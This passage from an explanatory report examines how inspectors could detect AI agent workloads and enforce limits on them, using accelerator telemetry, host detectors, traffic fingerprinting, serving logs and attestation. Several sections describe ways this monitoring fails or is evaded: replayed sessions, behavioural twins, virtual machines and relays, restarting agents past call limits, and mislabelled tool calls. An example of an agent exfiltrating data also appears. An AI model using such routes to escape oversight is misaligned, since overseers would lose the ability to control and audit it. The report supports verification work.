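| Average output | About 520 tokens | About 410 tokens |
| Input tokens per output token | 294 | 14 |

The coding agents' inputs were about 26 times as long on average, though their outputs were similar in length. Overall, 95.7% of the input tokens had already been processed and came from the cache. The median step reused 119,000 cached tokens, added 875 new ones and produced 214 output tokens.

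The comparison is imperfect. Zhu and colleagues recorded their own use of Claude Code and Codex, so their logs cover software development by a small group. The general service already included agents, and one of its popular models, MiniMax-M2.5, was heavily used for coding and agentic work. Excluding the agents might widen the gap.

Ordinary traffic may also be becoming more like agent traffic. On the general service, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 over the year, and users sent their next request sooner. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the growing use of agents may partly explain the shorter gaps between requests. A classifier trained on early 2025 traffic could have been out of date a year later.

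Very quick repeat requests don't separate the two groups well either. On the general service, about half of the repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one. Some may have come from agents, but others could have come from programs sending many independent requests at once.

### Which differences would reach the sensors

The long contexts are the most promising difference because they need a lot of memory. On an 80-gigabyte H100, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 gigabytes, leaving 64 for the KV cache. At about 131 kilobytes per token, a 119,000-token conversation needs 15.6 gigabytes, so only four would fit, compared with more than 370 conversations of 1,300 tokens.

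NVML's memory reading wouldn't show this difference, just as it wouldn't show a single agent's growing cache. The indirect effect could be more useful because a batch of only four conversations averages out less of the variation between them. One agent's pause could lower the chip's activity by a quarter if no other request were ready to take its place. Operators can reduce this effect by using models with compact caches or spreading one model over more chips.

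Moving caches between the chip and the host computer could leave a clearer sign. A server that keeps an agent's cache while a tool runs or the user thinks needs space for it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that waiting sessions would need about 1.9 times as much space as active ones if caches were kept for five minutes, and about five times as much if they were kept for an hour. Nixon and colleagues put the cache for a single 100,000-token context on MiniMax-M2.5 at about 27 gigabytes.

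If the server stores waiting caches in the host's memory, it has to move them back to the chip over PCIe, and NVML counts PCIe traffic. Repeated transfers of this size might distinguish a server full of coding agents from one handling short chats. Nobody appears to have tested this, and long conversations about large documents could cause similar transfers.

Power looks less promising because, on a server with good caching, agents would spend most of their time on the chip in decode, as chat users do. *AgentPerfBench* calculates that coding agents require about 13 times as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as chat does, enough that on an H100 arithmetic limits the agents and memory limits chat. That difference should affect power, but the calculation assumes the chip has to prefill the whole input. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, only about 4% of the input was outside the cache.

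The results also vary by model. On one H100 with prefix caching, Llama 3.1 8B completed 13.5 chat requests a second but only 2.4 coding-agent requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b completed slightly more coding-agent requests than chat requests, 16.5 a second compared with 15.3. A classifier trained to recognize coding agents on one model could easily be wrong about another. An inspector who knew which model and serving software the chip was running would have a better chance of identifying the workload.

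### The best possible accuracy

Whatever signals a classifier uses, its accuracy depends on how much the readings from agents differ from those from other inference. The total variation distance, D, measures this difference. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible readings. D is 0 if two sources produce each reading with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same reading.

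For an invented example, suppose that a monitor sorts each five-minute period into low, medium or high power:

| Reading | Agents | Other inference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| High | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so D is 0.2. The best a classifier can do is choose the more likely source for each reading, which here means saying "agent" only when power is high. It would be right about 50% of the agents and 70% of the rest. If the two groups are equally common, its accuracy is 60%, which agrees with the general formula:

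best possible accuracy = (1 + D) ÷ 2

An exact replay has the same distribution of readings as the original session, so D is 0 and the best possible accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, no matter how long the observation lasts.

If D is above 0, watching for longer can help a great deal. In the example, about 50 of 100 periods of agent activity would have high power, compared with about 30 of 100 for other inference. Classifying the workload as an agent whenever more than 40 periods were high would be right about 98% of the time if the periods were independent. They might not be, because a scripted workflow that resembles an agent in one period will probably resemble one in the next.

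Batching, slow sensors and power smoothing all lower D. Mixing in unrelated work or recording a signal less precisely can't increase D, and can reduce it severely. Suppose each agent needs a server half the time, and an inspector who knows exactly how many agents need it at one moment has to decide whether 100 or 101 are connected. D is about 0.04, so the best possible accuracy is 52%. The real task is harder, because a power meter doesn't count active agents, and the inspector would also need to know whether the extra user was an agent.

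### One session, one server or a whole fleet

Whether a detector can identify a single session depends mainly on whether that session has the chip to itself. On a dedicated chip, a detector might recognise a typical agent, although it couldn't rule out a script. On a busy shared server, power and memory readings don't show which user caused which part of the load, so picking out one session from them is close to impossible. An inspector would need records of individual requests.

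On a shared server, a more realistic aim is to estimate whether agents account for most of the traffic, because inspectors could watch for days and wouldn't have to assign each burst of work to a user. They could look for frequent large cache transfers and signs that the chip has room for only a few conversations. The estimate would describe the mix of work on the server but wouldn't identify the customers running agents. No published study has tested such an estimate.

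A meter for a whole fleet would show almost no trace of individual loops. It would still show use rising and falling over the day, and agents that worked without people might flatten that pattern by keeping the chips busy at night. But coding agents that wait for their developers would follow the working day, as chatbots do, and a company that translated documents in bulk overnight would flatten the pattern without using any agents.

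### Limits that leave no trace

Finding out whether a system is a bounded service is even harder, because that depends on what the system has permission to do and what makes it stop. Even a perfect agent detector would show only that a model was choosing the steps.

An agent's permissions need not affect the chip. One coding agent may have access to a single folder, while another has access to every server in the company. If both repair the same program, they can send the same requests and receive the same answers, even though the second agent could have done more.

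A stopping rule, like the 30-call limit in the earlier example, leaves no sign until the system reaches it. Suppose a company sets the limit at 100 model calls per request. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, 99% of requests needed no more than about 87 calls, so on similar work the limit would affect fewer than one request in 100. For a single request, D is therefore below 0.01, and even an inspector who can see every call cannot reach 50.5% accuracy.

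If such an inspector saw a request continue past 100 calls, that would prove the declared limit wasn't working. If no request went that far, the limit might be in place, or the agent might not have had a job that needed more calls.

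## Evidence from outside the accelerator

An agent's loop runs in ordinary software, which leaves traces on the machine that hosts it, on the network and in the records of the company that serves the model. These traces can show things that a power or memory reading can't, such as which program sent a request and what instructions the model returned.

### The path of one action

Suppose the coding agent from the introduction runs on a developer's laptop and uses a model in a cloud data centre. When the model generates a tool call to run the failing test, the serving software encrypts the call and sends it to the laptop. The agent decrypts the call, runs the test and returns the output over the same encrypted connection.

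Each observer along the way gets a different part of this:

| Observer | What they can record |
|---|---|
| Someone with a probe on the accelerator | A period of decode, followed by a pause or other users' work |
| The company serving the model | The customer's account, the text of the tool call, and later the text of the test's output |
| A network operator between the two | The size, timing and direction of encrypted packets, and the address at each end |
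| Whoever manages the laptop | The agent program, its connection to the model service, the command it runs and the files it changes |

The company serving the model sees the model's request and the result the laptop returned, but it has no direct evidence that the test ran. The laptop could return a made-up result.

Some services run the tools on the provider's own servers instead. The provider can then record every action, while someone watching the user's connection may see only the first prompt and the final reply. Other tools belong to third parties. A search company, for example, receives the query but may not know that a model wrote it. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (Asgar, Nguyen and Katti, 2025) describes calls to outside tools as needing little processing or memory on the machine that makes them, but taking an unpredictable amount of time.

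### Work on the host machine

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* presents AgentSysBench, a set of ten applications with software for measuring what each part of the system does. The applications include Claude Code, Codex, a desktop agent that operates a computer, and a research agent that runs machine-learning experiments. In five of the ten, tools and their environments took about as much time as the model or more. The desktop environment accounted for over 70% of the desktop agent's running time, and experiments accounted for 90% of the research agent's running time.

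These shares are far above the 2% to 29% that Yuan and colleagues measured for tools. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. In AgentSysBench, Claude Code handled six types of request, and the model took up to 90% of the time on some while tools took up to 84% on others. The same program can therefore spend most of its time on either the model or tools.

Agents often run commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. In the median session, the sandbox's memory use peaked at about 0.8 gigabytes, but compiling and testing software pushed the highest peak to 28 gigabytes.

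When the sandbox is on the customer's own machine, the cloud company can't measure any of this. A test that fills 28 gigabytes of a laptop's memory for five minutes shows up in the data centre only as a five-minute gap between two requests, which would look the same if the developer had taken a break. If the customer rents a whole server and runs the agent there, the cloud company can measure the load on the ordinary processors as well as on the accelerators. But the customer can move the tools to another machine without changing how the agent works.

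An inspector with readings from both kinds of processor could check whether the ordinary processors start work whenever the accelerator pauses. This would be better evidence than the pauses alone, since both are idle while a person reads a reply. It still wouldn't show whether a model or a programmer chose each step. One of the ten applications is a fixed pipeline that looks up documents related to a question and passes them to the model. The ordinary processors do plenty of work in this pipeline, in an order that a programmer set in advance. In a variant, a model first decides whether to look anything up, and it skipped the lookup for 90% of the questions. Steps that vary from one request to the next might mean that a model is making choices, but they could also come from branches in an ordinary program.

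The host also holds evidence of agents that are waiting. The paper analyses 178,799 sessions from a single day on three deployed products: a coding agent, a search assistant and an assistant similar to the office-work agent OpenClaw. In the coding agent's 35,037 sessions, the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools. The agent paused to wait for approval, instructions or another agent. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. During a pause, the agent doesn't use the accelerator, but its sandbox stays on the host. A human programmer's remote workspace can also stay open overnight, so an open sandbox doesn't prove that an agent is using it.

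### Finding agents on company computers

Software installed on the machine can look for the agent program itself. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a Windows detector to help companies find agents their staff use without approval.

They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software packages. Someone could also write what they call a behavioural twin of any agent, which makes the same connections and runs the same commands at the same times but connects to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that uses only behaviour has to label both the same way. This resembles the replay argument about chips, except that a computer often has a record of which service each program contacts.

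Their detector, called Agent Detector, uses that record. Its main rule flags a program as a probable agent if the program talks to a language model and has started a shell, which is a program for running commands. Canale and Soulis compared it with two rules that use only behaviour. They tested all three on 12 simulated agents and nine ordinary workloads, three of which were twins:

| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Ordinary workloads flagged (of 9) |
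|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of script-running programs, such as Python | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The table gives the majority result over five runs on one workstation, and it probably overstates how well Agent Detector works. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results on the same tests, and the detector caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. It also flagged a script that contacted a model but had no tools, so a flag may just mean that a program uses a model.

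A more basic problem is that no model made decisions in these tests. Most of the simulated agents contacted a real model service with an invalid key, received an error message, and ran a fixed, harmless command anyway. This avoided charges, but it means the detector found scripts that contact a model service and run commands. It would flag a scripted workflow for the same reason, so it can't show whether a model chose the commands.

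The detector is designed to scan once an hour, so it can miss agents that connect only briefly. When Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent at 40 random moments while it was working, they detected it 15 times. If scans succeed independently at that rate, eight hourly scans would catch an agent that works all day about 98% of the time, but a single scan would usually miss an agent that works for only an hour.

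Some model services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to find the service's name in the computer's temporary record of recent lookups. In the tests, the entries expired within five minutes, after which the detector could no longer identify a connection that was still open. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unknown relay server. A treaty inspector would face a determined opponent with full control of the computer, and Canale and Soulis say that such a user can evade their detector.

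### Encrypted network traffic

Encryption hides the text that passes between a user and a model service, but not the size, timing and direction of the packets that carry it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a classifier that uses these packet features. The researchers tested it on 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that can call tools such as web browsing and image generation. An automated browser sent each GPT about 150 prompts while another program recorded the packets. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes going each way in each slice, and passes the counts to a neural network.

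AgentPrint achieves an F1 score of 0.866 at identifying which of the 50 GPTs a user is talking to. The study counts all 50 as agents, so the score doesn't measure how well AgentPrint separates agents from plain chat.

A second test comes closer. The classifier sorted GPT conversations into plain text, image generation, document analysis, calls to outside services, and replies that sent the user to another website. The paper gives the F1 score as 0.924 in its main text and 0.889 in its appendix. Tool use can therefore produce different network traffic from plain text, at least in these GPTs. But Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts to trigger each GPT's special functions, dropped text-only conversations with fewer than 500 characters, and preferred prompts that needed only one exchange. A short conversation in which a GPT makes one image is very different from an agent run with a hundred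 model calls.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected traffic from both chat and teams of agents, but used them for separate tests:

| Traffic | What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 chat exchanges | Which of ten models was answering | 97.7% | 10% |
| The same exchanges, using replies only | Which of six types of prompt the user had sent | 67.4% | 17% |
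| Thousands of runs by teams of two to five agents | Which of ten types of task the team was doing | Up to 90.7% | 10% |

None of these tests involved distinguishing agent traffic from chat traffic. The last one does show that an agent's calls carry information about its work. The pattern of activity identified the type of task 54% to 59% of the time, even without measurements of packet or data size.

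The results also depended on how the agents were organised. In some runs they communicated directly, and in others they went through a central planner. A classifier was right 83% of the time when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but only 52% when tested on the other. An agent detector could have the same weakness, because developers often change how their agents work. The test conditions were also cleaner than those on a real network. All the agents used the same small model, and Pouryousef and colleagues recorded their traffic inside the test machine, before internet delays could affect it.

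An agent that runs on the customer's machine might have a simpler signature, because it may upload the whole conversation for every model call. At step 261 of one session from the deployed coding agent, the model's input was 166,721 tokens and its output was 151. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 670 kilobytes of input and 600 bytes of output, a ratio of about 1,100 to 1. In an ordinary chat, the user often sends a short question and receives a long answer.

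The ratio on the network would be lower than this, because services that stream replies add data to each piece of the reply. This signature would disappear if the provider stored the conversation and the customer sent only the new text. A program that asks brief questions about long documents could also produce it. No published study appears to have tested whether it can separate agents from chat.

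### What serving logs record

The company that serves the model has the requests themselves, so it doesn't need to infer anything from packet sizes. For each one, it can log the account, the time, the number of tokens and any tools the model may use. Here is an invented log of the coding agent's repair:

| Call | Time since last reply | Input tokens | Source of the new text | What the model asked for |
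|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 6,000 | User | Run the test |
| 2 | 8 seconds | 7,500 | Tool | Open a file |
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 10,000 | Tool | Edit the file |
| 4 | 0.1 seconds | 10,500 | Tool | Run the test |
| 5 | 8 seconds | 11,000 | Tool | Nothing: final answer |

A log of customer requests is close to a direct record of an agent loop, and it requires no chip telemetry. The log lists each customer's requests separately, so the loop is still visible even if the chip processed several customers' requests in one batch.

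However, the "source" column depends on the customer's software. Many model services have special fields for tool calls and results, but customers could instead have the model write its commands as ordinary text, then return the results as if a user had typed them. Timing would help expose this, because a person can't type 2,400 tokens in a tenth of a second, though they could paste them fairly quickly.

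Logs also weaken the replay argument. Someone who replays an old agent session through a provider's service can send the same prompts but normally can't make the model repeat its old replies. The model's new reply will usually differ from the old one in the next prompt, so the server can't reuse that part of its cache. A provider could look for such mismatches without reading the text, but some real agents would cause them too. In AgentSysBench, Claude Code took up to 99% of its input from the cache, while a web-research agent that rearranged its context at every step took 1% or less. A company that runs its own model could also avoid the mismatches by forcing the model to repeat the old replies.

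The long pauses can make it hard to tell where a session ends. Agents also shorten their context by having the model summarise it. The deployed coding agent did this 3,170 times in the day's records, and 99% of the summaries cut the context by more than 70%. The next prompt is much shorter and begins differently, so an analyst who groups requests by their shared opening text would wrongly count a new session. An identifier that stays the same throughout the session would solve this, if the customer's software supplies a genuine one.

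Account names are also incomplete evidence. A customer can divide an agent's work among several accounts. Canale and Soulis also describe aggregators, companies that resell access to many providers' models. A provider may have a single account for an aggregator that sends requests from thousands of people. If someone runs an open model on their own machine, no provider has a log of it.

Developers already use information at this level to watch their agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes monitoring an agent's sequence of actions, which can reveal a problem that no single action does. For example, an agent might have good reasons to read a password file, compress a folder or connect to a new server, but doing all three in a row would be worrying.

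The deployed coding agent in the AgentSysBench paper makes extra model calls to check actions for safety and to detect runs that have stopped making progress. Excluding context summarising, such supporting tasks took 2,684 model calls across one day's 35,037 sessions, or about one per 13 sessions. At least in this product, they added little to total computing.

The provider can't tell from a log whether an agent has a limit it hasn't reached, but it can set its own limit. If the provider's server refuses the 31st call in a session, the provider knows that the limit exists and works. A limit on the whole account would be harder to avoid, because the customer could get around a session limit by starting a new session with a summary of the old one.

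### Signed statements about software

Logs are useful to a provider that wants to know what its customers are doing. An inspector checking the provider has less reason to trust them, because the provider could delete or rewrite entries. With attestation, the inspector can get evidence about the provider's software that doesn't depend on the provider's word. In a typical design, it works like this:

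1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one.
2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip computes a hash of the first program before running it. That program does the same for the next one, and so on until the serving software is running.
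3. The chip adds each hash to a record that software can extend but can't rewrite.
4. Before loading the model, the software computes a hash of the weights and adds that to the record too.
5. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the record, so the owner can't reuse an old statement.
6. The inspector checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the record with the one that the approved software and model would produce.

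Step 3 uses a simple formula:

new record = hash of (old record + hash of the next program)

Here "+" means joining the two hashes end to end. If the owner alters one program in the sequence or a single weight in the model, the record changes at that point and stays different through every later step. On an AI server, the host processor and the accelerator may each need to sign a statement, because each runs part of the software.

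A matching record shows exactly which software the machine loaded, but not what that software does. To learn that, inspectors have to read the code or rely on someone who has. If the code can only run forward passes on fixed weights, the machine isn't training, but if the code includes a backward pass and an optimizer update, the machine may be. Checking the code could settle the question more directly than measuring power or memory. Like Shavit's proposed snapshots of the weights, the record could also expose a machine that generates rollouts for reinforcement learning, if the software hashes every set of weights it loads.

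The record covers what the machine loaded, which may not be everything it ran. If the approved software accepts plug-ins or has a security flaw, the owner might run other code without changing the record. Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chip could eventually have the smallest margin of error of all their verification methods, but they list several unsolved problems. One is how to verify a workload's code and the location of its model and data when the owner is trying to obscure them. Another is how to check that a chip matches its published design, since an untrusted supplier could have altered it. Chips that aren't secure enough might need to be replaced.

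Attestation can also make serving logs more trustworthy. If the approved serving software signs the entries and numbers them in order, the owner can't change or remove one without leaving evidence. An inspector could then rely on the log's times and token counts, though the accuracy of the tool fields would still depend on the customer.

None of this shows whether an agent is using the model if the agent's loop runs on another machine. The same serving software and weights can answer a translator's request and a coding agent's, and the signed record would be identical. To cover the loop, the customer's machine would have to sign a statement about the agent program, and the serving software would have to refuse requests from machines without one. Inspectors could then find the 30-call limit in the agent program's code, even if no agent had ever reached it.

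Finding the limit still wouldn't prove that the system is a bounded service. A second program could restart the agent each time it stopped and give it another 30 calls. To rule this out, the signed software would have to include everything that can start the agent, or keep a count of calls that carries over after a restart. One of the agent's tools could also run an agent of its own if the tool is on an unsigned machine.

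### Comparing the four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can identify | Who has to cooperate | Content it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host machine | Programs that contact a model and run commands; sandboxes left open | Whoever manages each machine where the loop might run | Names of programs and services, and more if the monitor reads commands or files |
| Network traffic | The likely model, GPT or type of task, if the classifier has seen examples | The network operator, but not the user or the provider | No text, but strong hints about what the user is doing |
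| Serving logs | The account, tool calls, timing and order of requests | The provider, and customers whose software labels tool use correctly | Anything from token counts to whole conversations |
| Attestation | The exact software and model that a machine loaded | The chip's maker, the machine's owner, and the software's developer, who has to let inspectors read the code | No user text, but inspectors may see secret code |

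Network monitoring needs the least cooperation, but it can reveal a lot about people even if the monitor reads none of their text. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people which GPTs they used and tried to guess each person's type of occupation from the answers. Their top three guesses from 12 types included the right one for 69.1% of the people, compared with 25% for random guessing. Someone who could identify the GPTs from encrypted traffic could make similar guesses without asking.

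A monitor on the host machine can avoid reading conversations, as Canale and Soulis's detector does. The detector still has to read some programs' settings from memory. These settings can include the keys to online accounts, which the detector filters out before saving anything.

Providers could log only the times, token counts and tool names for each request, which would protect most of a customer's text and still show an agent loop. But if the log says only "run command", a reader can't tell whether the agent is testing a program or deleting a company's backups.
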